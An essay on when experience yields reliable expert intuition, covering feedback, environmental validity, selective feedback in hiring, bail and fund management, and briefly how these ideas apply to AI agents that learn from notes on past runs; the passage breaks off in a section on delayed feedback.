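# What human expertise under poor feedback predicts about AI agents

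## When does experience make an expert's intuition reliable?

Expert intuition is the ability of an experienced person to assess a situation and know what to do without working through the alternatives. Some firefighters, nurses and chess players have it. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters mostly lack it, though they may be just as experienced and confident. Psychologists trace much of the difference to the conditions under which people learn. Experience produces reliable intuition when the situations people face follow stable patterns and they find out about their mistakes soon and clearly. Otherwise, it tends to produce confidence without skill. This finding is also relevant to AI, because developers have begun to build systems that learn from records of their own past work, sometimes without feedback on their mistakes.

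### Two traditions, one account

The clearest statement of these conditions is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. They had expected to disagree, but over several years of joint work they found that they agreed most of the time. Kahneman belonged to the "heuristics and biases" school, which studies how mental shortcuts lead people into error. Klein belonged to "naturalistic decision making", whose researchers watch experienced people at work to learn how they do it so well.

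The founding evidence for Kahneman's school was a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies comparing human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in almost every case, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Klein's school began with research on fire commanders. Under time pressure, commanders usually came up with one option, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if nothing went wrong. If something did, they adjusted the plan or went on to the next idea. Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two options. Researchers in Klein's tradition also studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot infants developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, but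 interviewers identified a set of cues by going through particular cases with them. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

The schools also measure expertise differently. Klein's colleagues compare a professional with their best peers, while Kahneman's compare the professional with the best statistical model of the same information. A clinician can outperform every novice and still be less accurate than the statistical model, so some of the old disagreement was about which comparison to use.

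The two men shared a theory of intuition, which they took from Herbert Simon, a psychologist who also built early computer models of thought. In Simon's *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), the situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he concluded. Chess is the standard example. By one estimate that Simon helped to make, a master remembers 50,000 to 100,000 familiar patterns. A master who plays many weaker opponents at once moves fast and hardly looks ahead, yet by Simon's account plays only a little worse than in a tournament. Simon described the stored knowledge as a long list of if-then rules, like an indexed encyclopedia, and he thought this description fitted expert computer programs as well as people.

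If intuition is recognition, it can be only as good as what the person has stored in memory. Kahneman and Klein derive two requirements from this. The environment must contain valid cues, whether or not anyone can name them, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. When both requirements are met, they expect people with enough talent to develop skill eventually. Their article interprets earlier research and reports no new experiment, and they credit others with anticipating much of it.

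### Validity and feedback

In this literature, an environment's validity is how stable and informative the links are between observable cues and what happens later. A burning building that is about to collapse very likely gives early signs. Public information about a company very likely doesn't show where its share price will go, because if it did, buyers and sellers would already have moved the price.

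Kahneman and Klein class poker as a high-validity game even though it involves a lot of chance. A player who bets only when the odds are 60 to 40 in her favor will lose about four such hands in ten but come out ahead, and over thousands of hands she can learn to recognize those bets. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes picking stocks as more like rolling dice. Kahneman obtained eight years of results for some 25 wealth advisers at one firm and checked whether those who did well in one year did well in another. Across the 28 possible pairs of years, the average correlation was 0.01. If the results had depended on skill, the better advisers would have stayed near the top.

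Feedback is information about whether an action or judgment was right. In a low-feedback domain, learners find out about most of their mistakes late, unclearly, or not at all. A domain can have high or low validity and, separately, high or low feedback, which gives four combinations.

| | Prompt, clear feedback | Late, unclear or missing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **High validity** | Anesthesiology: the patient's state responds to the doctor's choices within minutes | Radiology: the image holds real signs of disease, but the reader may never hear how the case turned out |
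| **Low validity** | Stock picking: the market delivers a result every day, and the result is mostly noise | Long-range political forecasting: the outcome takes years to arrive, and the available signs say little about it |

Poor performance can look the same in three of these cells, but the remedies differ. Low validity limits skill no matter how much people practice. Some skill may still be possible. Kahneman and Klein accept that where cues are weak but real, a formula can beat people by applying them consistently, though its accuracy is still limited. When feedback is missing, the cues are still there to be learned. If a hospital sent its radiologists the later surgical findings for each scan they read, their judgment should improve. Such repairs may be expensive, and for some decisions nobody ever observes the outcome, but in principle people could learn the skill.

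An unpredictable task and poor feedback are harder to tell apart than the table makes them look. Kahneman and Klein cite the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. They take the consistency of that failure as a sign that the task itself is impossible. But they also note that the feedback professionals get on their long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", so either problem, or both, could explain the failure. Separating the two would require a forecaster with much better feedback, or one better at finding weak signals.

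The two conditions don't have a threshold either. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that major corporate decisions fall short of high validity but have enough structure that executives should listen to their intuitions, as one input to test. Kahneman was warier and would trust people mainly on problems they had faced many times, such as a common operation for a surgeon.

Robin Hogarth, another psychologist of judgment, supplied a related pair of terms. In a kind learning environment, what people experience while learning matches what they must later judge. In a wicked one it systematically does not, as when a personnel manager sees the later work only of the candidates she hired. Kind does not mean easy: Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, count an environment as kind even when it is noisy, provided the noise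 is random, and they point out that with enough noise people could predict worse there than in some wicked environments. (The "wicked problems" of planning theory are a different idea. They are social problems that nobody can define conclusively or solve once and for all.)

### Why confidence is a poor guide

People cannot feel which of their intuitions come from skill. Kahneman learned this in the 1950s as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he helped assess candidates for officer training. In one test, eight strangers had to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall without the log touching the ground or the wall. He and a colleague watched who took charge and who gave up, and felt that they were seeing each man's true nature. Every few months they compared their forecasts with the judgments of commanders at the training school, and the forecasts were always little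 better than guesses. Yet the two assessors felt just as sure about each new batch of candidates.

Kahneman called this the illusion of validity, meaning confidence in a judgment beyond what the evidence justifies. The episode also shows that feedback can have very little effect. The assessors received a statistic about their forecasts in general, months afterwards, and it did not change their impression of the individual man they were assessing.

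Kahneman later explained this by describing confidence as a feeling. It depends mostly on how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind, neither of which measures the quality of the evidence. For example, an employer may be reassured when three references for an applicant agree on every point, but if all three writers got their impressions from the same former boss, the employer has only one piece of evidence. Kahneman and Klein warn that people tend to be overconfident in judgments based on evidence that is both redundant and flimsy.

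Wrong intuitions also feel much like right ones, since both come from memory automatically. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, nearly everyone thinks at once of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, yet about half of the students at highly selective American universities answered wrong, as did about 90 percent at somewhat less selective ones. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise anyone weighing a judgment to look at the validity of the environment and the judge's history of learning it, because the judge's confidence is much weaker evidence.

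Researchers can still test whether stated confidence is justified by measuring calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches how often the person is right. If someone is "80 percent sure" of each of 100 judgments and 80 prove correct, they are well calibrated at that level. If only 60 prove correct, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Calibration is not the same as skill at telling cases apart. Take a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100:

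- One forecaster says "30 percent" every day. Her calibration is perfect, and her forecasts are no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella.
- Another says "60 percent" on 40 days, of which 24 turn out wet, and "10 percent" on the other 60, of which 6 do. He is just as well calibrated and far more useful.
- A third says "60 percent" before every wet day and "40 percent" before every dry one. Her numbers are badly off, yet she separates wet days from dry ones without a single error.

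Low validity limits only the ability to tell cases apart. Someone with no skill at predicting which of two stocks will do better can answer "fifty-fifty" each time and be perfectly calibrated. Overconfidence in a low-validity field is therefore a separate mistake from lacking a skill that nobody could have. People could correct it by recording how sure they were and what happened, which again takes feedback.

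### From experts to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how it continues) that uses tools such as a web browser to complete a task over many steps. A verifier is an automatic check, such as a software test or a known answer, that scores what an AI system produces. Experience memory is the notes that an agent writes about past runs and reads before later ones, while the model itself stays unchanged. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the agent attempts each task with its current notes, and an updating step then uses those notes and a record of the attempt to produce the notes for the next task. The verifier scores each attempt 1 or 0, and the agent may or may not see the score. In one format from *ExpHarness* (2026), a note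 has a title, a one-sentence description and one to three sentences of lessons, which a model writes after comparing a failed attempt with the expected answer. Notes can also be false, as when an agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) recorded that a usable way of stacking blocks was unreliable.

An agent that consults such notes comes close to Simon's description of an expert. The new task is a cue that brings up a stored lesson, and the agent acts on it. If the analogy holds, the lessons should be trustworthy only where the domain has regularities to learn and a verifier or a person reports mistakes. Many of the jobs that people might give to agents do not obviously meet the feedback condition. If agents are like human experts, they will accumulate experience and confidence in those jobs without getting better. It may also matter, as it does for people, whether the domain has little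 to learn or has plenty but mistakes go unreported. However, agents may not follow the human pattern, because they start with a vast amount of knowledge from text that no apprentice has, and their memory is a file that someone else can open and correct.

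## How well do professionals judge when feedback is poor?

Professionals who rarely learn of their mistakes tend to judge less accurately than their years of experience would suggest. In some fields a simple formula does better than they do, and in one kind of decision a random choice does too. The cause is harder to establish because outcomes in fields with poor feedback are often also hard to predict, and few researchers have changed one condition while keeping the other fixed.

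### Occupations with and without experts

By the early 1990s, research on experts had reached two opposite conclusions. Cognitive scientists had found impressive skill, while decision researchers kept finding that experts did little better than beginners. The two groups had simply studied different kinds of work, as the psychologist James Shanteau argued in *Competence in experts* (1992). Decision researchers had mostly looked at people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive scientists had concentrated on subjects that hold still, such as physics. Shanteau also went through the evidence on individual occupations, and Kahneman and Klein summarize what he found:

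- Real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts.
- Poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.
- Both, depending on the task, among nurses, physicians and auditors.

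He then looked for features of the work that separated the good performers from the poor ones. Experts did well where outcomes were predictable, where they had a lot of experience and good feedback, and where the thing they judged stayed the same while they judged it, like a soil sample and unlike a patient in therapy.

These features tend to occur together, so the lists cannot show which matters most. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that clinical psychologists' predictions are difficult because much human behavior depends on many hidden factors, and that psychologists may never learn for certain whether a patient had a given condition. Either problem could have produced the poor results.

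The answer also depends on whom researchers count as an expert. Many studies rely on credentials or colleagues' opinions. Larrick and Feiler instead require repeatable superior performance, because an astrologer can reason fluently and consistently about the stars without being able to predict anything. By their standard, when "experts" in an occupation do no better than novices, the occupation has credentials but no demonstrated expertise.

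### Skill in one task and not in the next

Nurses, physicians and auditors are the clearest cases of fractionated expertise, in which people have real skill in some tasks of their profession and little in others, and the boundary is hard to see. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are like this. The causes probably differ among their examples.

Auditors may be good at judging "hard" data, such as the money customers owe a company, but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Missing feedback is a likely reason, since an auditor who overlooks a fraud may never hear about it. The evidence is thin, because Kahneman and Klein got the example from Shanteau in a personal communication. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail. They can check temperature forecasts every day and hail forecasts much less often, but hail may also be less predictable.

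Low validity is the better explanation for financial analysts. An analyst may be good at estimating what a company is worth but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Larrick and Feiler describe something similar in American football. Players picked early in the annual professional draft tend to have better careers, so the scouts have skill. But no team picks reliably better than the others, because they all employ good scouts. Comparing scouts only with each other would wrongly suggest that they had no skill.

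Kahneman and Klein agree that professionals can be overconfident outside the tasks they have mastered. Kahneman thinks fractionated expertise contributes to the illusion of validity. A finance professional or psychotherapist gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, becomes confident, and stays confident when making long-term ones. Klein has studied weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, who seem more careful and typically refuse to give judgments outside their area. He notes that they work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. If he is right, good feedback may teach people the limits of their skill as well as the skill itself. Both men were generalizing from the professions they knew best, and neither measured this.

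### People against formulas

Much of the evidence on professional judgment comes from studies that compare people's predictions with those of formulas, like the studies Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954. A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that the formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The formulas had some of their largest advantages in predicting college grades, suicide attempts, job turnover and the length of psychiatric hospital stays. The meta-analysis left out predictions about things other than people, such as the weather and horse races, so it doesn't cover some of the fields where human forecasters do best.

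In these comparisons, the formulas rarely did worse than the professionals, though they were often wrong too. Kahneman and Klein attribute the clinicians' results to low validity, and note that none of these studies found clinicians overlooking a strong cue that the formula used. The clinicians did worse because they missed weak cues or applied them inconsistently.

Low validity is only part of the explanation, though. If a formula predicts an outcome with some accuracy, the outcome must be at least that predictable, so clinicians who had the same information and did worse were not using all of it. Missing feedback might be the reason. A statistician builds such a formula from past cases with known outcomes, and the clinicians may never have learned how those cases turned out.

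Lewis Goldberg's 1970 study removed this advantage. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from a personality test whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Others had independently classified the patients. For each clinician, Goldberg calculated how much weight that person seemed to give each of the test's 11 scales. This gave him a statistical copy of every clinician, built only from the clinician's own judgments, with no information about the correct answers. When the clinicians and their copies judged new cases, the copies were almost always more accurate.

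Kahneman and Klein see only one plausible explanation. People often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice, while a formula always gives the same answer, so copying a clinician's average habits removes the random variation around them. Researchers in the tradition of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who model both the judge and the task, can express this as a product of three correlations, each usually between 0 and 1:

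accuracy = predictability × weighting × consistency

Predictability is how closely the best possible formula tracks the outcome. Weighting is how closely the judge's average habits match that formula. Consistency is how closely the judge's answers follow those habits. (The full equation has another term, for useful insight that a weighted sum of the cues cannot express.) If the three values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.75, the judge's answers correlate with the outcome at 0.36, the product of the three. The statistical copy is perfectly consistent, so it reaches 0.48, and the best formula reaches 0.6.

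The equation also helps separate low validity from missing feedback. Low validity means the outcome is hard to predict. Missing feedback should mainly damage the weighting, because people need outcomes to learn which cues matter. Inconsistency is a third problem. A 2008 meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth found that consistency accounted for much of the formulas' advantage, so poor feedback doesn't explain all of it. Feedback might not fix inconsistency, because a clinician who rarely sees the same file twice has no easy way to notice that her answers vary.

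Some of the variation may be deliberate. According to CogSci Summaries, a website that condenses research papers, a 1991 review by Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson argued that experts use different information in different cases and combine it through special rules. For instance, an admissions officer might consider an applicant only if both grades and test scores are good. Rules like this could capture something that a weighted sum misses. But if Goldberg's clinicians had used good rules, they should have beaten their copies.

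Researchers can hold contests between professionals and formulas only in fields with a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that do not change too quickly, because a formula needs all three. We can therefore learn little from them about how well a fire commander judges an unusual building.

### Confidence compared with results

People who say they are 90 percent sure of a prediction are typically right about 70 percent of the time. Some professionals are much better calibrated. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler in which it rained 90 percent of the time when weather forecasters gave a 90 percent chance of rain. Other researchers found that experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses were also close to perfectly calibrated.

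Larrick and Feiler attribute these successes to good feedback and a predictable task. Feedback probably matters more here, since people can be well calibrated even when outcomes are hard to predict, as long as they often find out how their estimates turn out. Weather forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, always by the same definition of rain, and they get this feedback for years.

Emergency physicians learn much less about their decisions. They see what happens to a patient in the first hours and often nothing afterward. Any later news is hard to interpret because other doctors have treated the patient in the meantime. Patients who come back are also unrepresentative, so they can mislead a doctor about how well the original treatments worked. These problems are a reason to expect poor calibration in emergency medicine, but they don't show how confident the doctors are.

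These groups differ in more than feedback. Bettors who often misjudge the odds lose money and may give up, so experienced bettors could be well calibrated partly because the others have left. Forecasters have to put numbers on their uncertainty as part of the job. A doctor who never does so has no record of estimates to check, even after learning every patient's outcome.

### Whether practice helps

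Practice clearly helps in many fields. According to Larrick and Feiler, masters of a field usually have about ten years or 10,000 hours of experience, though some chess players have become grandmasters after only 3,000 hours. These figures come from people who succeeded, and people with little natural ability often quit early, so the figures do not show how much an ordinary person would gain from the same practice. Improvement also levels off when the work stops being challenging, so thousands of hours of simple medical cases do not prepare a doctor for difficult ones.

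In a 2004 experiment, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of the features visible in the photograph, or from the list followed by the photograph. Residents, who were still in training, were more accurate if they read the list before looking at the photograph, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list. Experience had apparently given them their own way of finding the relevant features, and the list interfered with it.

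In early studies, however, practicing clinical psychologists were no better at diagnosis than psychology students, and later reviews reached similar conclusions. Goldberg's statistical copies of clinicians got more out of the same kind of test data than the clinicians did, which makes it less convincing that students do as well because they soon learn everything the available cues can teach. But his result points to inconsistency at least as much as to a lack of feedback. Veterans and students also trained at different times, so veterans might have gained something from experience but lost that advantage because their training was out of date.

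Even a whole profession can fail to correct a mistake for a long time. Doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries although it harmed patients. They saw some patients recover and others die, but they had no comparison with similar patients who had not been bled.

### Fund managers who buy well and sell badly

Professional investors should need much the same knowledge to buy the stocks they expect to do well and to sell the ones they expect to do worst. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) compared how well the same managers did at each, using the daily holdings and trades of 783 portfolios from 2000 to 2016. The portfolios were worth about $573 million on average, and the data included 2.4 million purchases and 2.0 million sales. Pension funds and similar clients had hired most of the managers to pick stocks that would beat a market index. On average,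 the portfolios beat their index by about 2.6 percent a year.

The researchers compared each sale with raising the same money by selling another stock chosen at random from the portfolio. If a manager sells a stock that gains 10 percent over the next year while the other holdings gain 9 percent on average, the sale has cost 1 percent of the money involved. The researchers compared each purchase with spending the money on more of a randomly chosen stock that the manager already owned. Their main analysis also adjusted the returns for four standard kinds of risk, so that managers would get no credit merely for buying riskier stocks.

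| Result after one year, in percentage points of the money traded | Purchases | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, compared with a random choice | 1.16 better | 0.80 worse |
| Range across 11 ways of measuring it | 0.46 to 1.45 better | 0.49 to 1.04 worse |
| Trades in a company's stock on the day it reports earnings, compared with other days | No clear difference | 1.54 better |

Low validity cannot explain this pattern. If future returns were pure noise, managers' purchases and sales would both do about as well as random choices. Their purchases did better, so there was something to learn. Their sales did worse, and noise alone would not produce that result across two million trades, so they must have had a habit of selling the wrong stocks.

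The buying result seems to conflict with Kahneman and Klein's view that predicting individual stocks is close to impossible. But the edge is small and shows up only across a very large number of trades. Clients had also chosen these managers partly for their past returns, so the managers are not typical investors. Excluding the smallest companies shrinks the edge to 0.46 but leaves the loss on sales about the same. I therefore trust the selling result more than the buying one.

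Akepanidtaworn and colleagues found that managers were over 50 percent more likely to sell the stocks with the very best or very worst recent returns than stocks in the middle of the portfolio. Taxes do not explain this habit, since almost all the portfolios were tax-exempt. Company news does not explain it either, because managers holding the same stock on the same day were more likely to sell it if it stood out in their own portfolios. Purchases showed no such pattern. Among the stocks that stood out, managers tended to drop small positions that they had never built up, and these sales did especially badly. In the weeks when managers sold the most of these extreme performers, their sales cost them about 2.2 percentage points over the following year. In the weeks when they sold the fewest, the loss was too small to distinguish from zero. This difference appeared between weeks for the same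 manager, but the researchers found no similar pattern when they compared managers with each other.

The feedback experienced managers get may partly explain why they had not noticed their poor selling decisions. After a purchase, a stock stays in the portfolio and its results appear in every report, but after a sale it disappears. According to the researchers, common reporting standards make poor purchases much easier to spot than poor sales. An earlier draft, Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues (2019), adds that managers track their portfolios' returns closely but rarely, if ever, calculate what they gave up by selling. One manager told the researchers that after a sale he deleted the company's name from everything he was researching. Share prices are public, so managers could have looked up a stock a year after selling it.

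The researchers themselves put more weight on attention. In interviews, managers described looking for the next good stock as their real work, and one called selling "simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea." Their clients encourage this, because an interesting new idea helps a manager win business. The earnings-day result in the table supports the attention explanation. Managers have good reason to look closely at a company on the day it reports its results, and their sales on those days were about as good as their purchases. This suggests that they could sell well when they thought about it. The 2019 draft distinguishes them from ordinary cases of fractionated expertise because they did not seem to lack the skill.

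The earnings-day evidence is weaker than the main result. Few sales fell on those days, and the estimated improvement of 1.54 points has a standard error of 0.80, which makes it borderline by the usual statistical standard. Managers also have more information on those days, so their sales might improve even if they paid no more attention than usual. (Purchases did not improve, which counts somewhat against this, but that estimate is even less precise.)

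There are other reasons for caution. The researchers could not see trades within a day, and they could not fully rule out that large sales had moved prices, although the loss remained when they ignored the first week after each trade. One of them works for Inalytics, which supplied the data. The company sells portfolio monitoring to investors, so it has an interest in showing that managers need it. The study, by Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, was published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2023.

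The attention and feedback explanations are compatible, since inattention can explain why a manager sells carelessly on a particular day and missing feedback can explain why he still does so years later. But the researchers did not measure how much feedback each manager received, so the role of feedback remains an inference. Testing it would require sending a random group of managers regular reports on the stocks they had sold and checking whether their later sales improved.

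## How does missing feedback produce confidence without skill?

Most professionals get selective feedback, meaning feedback on only some of their cases, depending on what they decided or which mistakes happen to be visible. Fund managers who stop following the shares they sell, for example, still get plenty of feedback on the shares they keep. Someone who got no feedback at all might notice and become cautious, but selective feedback looks like an ordinary track record, and that record can be good even if the person has no skill.

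### Six ways the past can differ from the next case

Hogarth and colleagues divide learning from experience into two settings. In the learning setting, people find out how things go together. In the target setting, they use what they learned to predict or choose. Their example is a personnel manager who uses a test to predict how well applicants will do in a job. They describe six ways the two settings can relate.

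| How the settings relate | What happens in the hiring example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | Test scores predict job performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from random error | Scores predict performance, but imperfectly | Kind |
| The learning setting lacks some cases | The manager hires only people who score above 10, so he never sees how low scorers would have done | Wicked |
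| The learning setting includes cases that no longer occur | The local university has lowered its standards and the best candidates have stopped applying, but the manager doesn't know | Wicked |
| They overlap only in part, for systematic reasons | The people he hires get excellent mentors, so they do better than they otherwise would | Wicked |
| They have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | Wicked |

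More experience reduces random error because the noise averages out, but it does much less to correct a systematic mismatch. After ten more years of hiring only high scorers, the manager still won't know how low scorers would have performed.

The manager's own decisions create the gap in feedback in that example, but gaps can have other causes. Failed entrepreneurs disappear from view, so people overestimate the chances that a new business will succeed. A supervisor sees when an employee fails to finish the assigned work, but rarely sees how much more an employee who finished could have done.

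The manager who judges by appearance relies on a cue with low validity, so full information about every applicant would reveal that his method works poorly but would not improve it.

Hogarth and colleagues suggest that people don't correct for the mismatch because they assume by default that the future will resemble what they have seen. This assumption is simple, and often people need only a rough answer. Correcting for a mismatch also requires people to think about how they got their information, which they may not be able to do. Even someone who knows that some cases are missing has no obvious rule for filling them in. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, trace many errors of inference to the same assumption. The framework classifies errors, so it does not show how common each kind is.

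### The physician who spread typhoid

Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment comes from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. Early in the 20th century, a physician at a New York hospital became famous for recognizing typhoid fever before other doctors could. He believed that the appearance of the tongue revealed the disease, so he went from patient to patient feeling their tongues. His predictions always came true because he was spreading the infection with his hands.

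This doctor's feedback was good by the usual standards. It was frequent and clear, and it all confirmed his theory. But he had no comparison with similar patients whose tongues he had not touched, so each patient he infected made him more confident. Thomas told this anecdote decades later, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence about doctors.

When people act on a prediction, the action's influence on the outcome, called a treatment effect, can make the prediction come true. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, and they leave better tips. He could test his judgment by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. But if his judgment is sound, the test will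 cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people would necessarily choose to learn even if they understood the problem.

### A high success rate with no skill

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth had worked on this problem earlier. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in judgment*, asked how people can have so much confidence in judgments that research shows to be poor. They built a mathematical model of someone who makes a judgment, acts on it, and later uses the outcome to decide how good the judgment was. Three things besides skill affect the outcomes this person sees:

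- The base rate, which is the share of all candidates who would succeed anyway.
- The selection ratio, which is the share of candidates the person accepts.
- Treatment effects, such as the extra help that accepted candidates receive.

According to their 1981 review, the model produced overconfidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job that 60 of them would do well, and a manager picks 20 by drawing names from a hat. On average, 12 of the 20 will succeed, so he has a 60 percent success rate without any skill. Now suppose the company gives new employees good mentors, who help half of the 8 expected failures succeed. The manager's success rate rises to 80 percent. He never finds out that of the 80 applicants he rejected, 48 would have done well without mentors and 64 with them.

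A low selection ratio can make a slightly skilled manager look very good, because he hires only the applicants who impressed him most. The ratio makes no difference if he picks at random. The table below assumes that the manager's ratings and the applicants' later performance both follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0 between them means no skill and 1 means perfect skill.

| Correlation between ratings and performance | Applicants who would succeed without help | Applicants hired | Mentors rescue half of the failures | Hires who succeed |
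|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | Any share | No | 60% |
| 0 | 60% | Any share | Yes | 80% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 50% | No | 66% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 10% | No | 73% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 10% | Yes | 87% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 50% | No | 17% |

The manager in the last row is the best judge of the six but would have the lowest success rate. Anyone who looked only at that rate would promote the manager in the row above him.

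To measure his skill at hiring, a manager would have to compare the people he hired with the people he rejected. *Usefulness of Selection Devices*, a textbook chapter, explains that he can count how many hires did well and how many did badly. He also knows how many people he rejected, but not how many of them would have done well.

Few organizations ever have to accept people they rejected, so they rarely find out how those people would have done. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) opens with an exception. In 1979 the state legislature made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more students, whom it had first rejected largely because of their interviews. They did about as well as the students the school had originally chosen, so the interviewers' preferences had added little or nothing to the selection.

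Medicine often has a high base rate too, because many patients recover whatever the doctor does. In *House Calls*, Thomas recalls how his father, a doctor, became known as a healer after treating a man who had probably just passed a kidney stone. His father knew the truth but could do nothing about the reputation, which grew for the rest of his career. Hogarth called such tasks lenient. In his 2001 book, quoted in Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, he notes that emergency doctors often can't tell whether a task is lenient, since antibiotics will cure many conditions even if the diagnosis is vague.

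Memory makes this worse. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which people remembered how often an event had happened rather than the proportion of times it had. To work out a proportion, people also have to keep track of the times the event didn't happen. A manager with a 60 percent success rate has 12 successes to remember after 20 hires and 120 after 200. If he mostly remembers the successes, he will grow more confident every year without getting any better.

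### Outcomes that a decision hides

Judges face a similar problem when they decide whether a defendant can go free before trial. The court later learns whether a released defendant came back for trial or committed another crime, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. If a judge wrongly believes that a certain kind of defendant is dangerous and jails all of them, the judge will never see evidence against that belief.

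Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome from which a program learns. A program that learns from court records has the same gap as the judges, because earlier bail decisions removed some of the outcomes it should predict (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). This problem also occurs in child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear in the records only if the agency decided to investigate (*Ground(less) Truth*, 2023).

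Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found a partial way around the gap in bail data. As *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains, they relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 percent of defendants and another releases 80 percent. Their defendants should be similar on average. Researchers know how the people released by the lenient judge behaved. They can use a formula to choose which of these people to jail until only 80 percent of the lenient judge's original defendants remain free, then compare the formula's choices with the strict judge's.

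The method can't assess decisions about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes treating a decision in such cases as correct if the experts nearly always agree on it. That seems risky, because experts can share a mistake, as doctors did when they bled patients for centuries.

Judges may also know things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaved in court. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring this private information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading estimates of how well a program works. More recent work, such as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), therefore gives a range of estimates instead of a single one. So even careful statisticians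 with complete court files can't fully recover the missing feedback, and a judge relying on memory has much less to go on.

### Why one bad result can last

People also create selective feedback when they avoid whatever went badly last time. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove won't sit on any stove again, even a cold one.

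Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes the asymmetry that causes this effect. People who overrate an option keep choosing it, and the results correct them, but people who underrate an option stop choosing it, so they get no more results and keep their low opinion.

Suppose 100 managers use a method that works half the time, and each tries a new one that works 60 percent of the time. If they drop the new method for good when the first attempt fails, about 40 of them will give up the better method. If they instead try it three times and drop it when most attempts fail, about 35 will still give it up. Now suppose the new method works only 40 percent of the time. About 40 managers will succeed on the first try and keep using it, but they will soon learn from further use that it is worse. After a while, most of the remaining mistakes will be good methods that managers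 believe are bad.

Denrell and March argue that the habit of repeating what worked can make people resist change even if they don't dislike risk or uncertainty, the usual explanations for such resistance. Denrell's later work extends the theory to people who use a disappointing option less often without abandoning it. They still gather less evidence about it than about the options they like, so the bias shrinks but does not disappear.

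The same asymmetry applies to hiring. A manager will probably find out about a bad hire, but won't find out that a rejected candidate would have been the right one. Some AI agents also seem to draw firm conclusions too early. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) found that, in a card game with several decks, agents built on a GPT model tended to turn their first results into rules and stick to them.

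### Feedback that arrives late

Even complete feedback can mislead people if it comes long after the decision. A chess player who loses after 40 moves knows something went wrong, but not which move caused the loss. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems*, a simulation study of learning in organizations, gives drug development as another example. Developing a drug takes about ten years on average, and companies make the early decisions without any clear sign of whether those choices will succeed.

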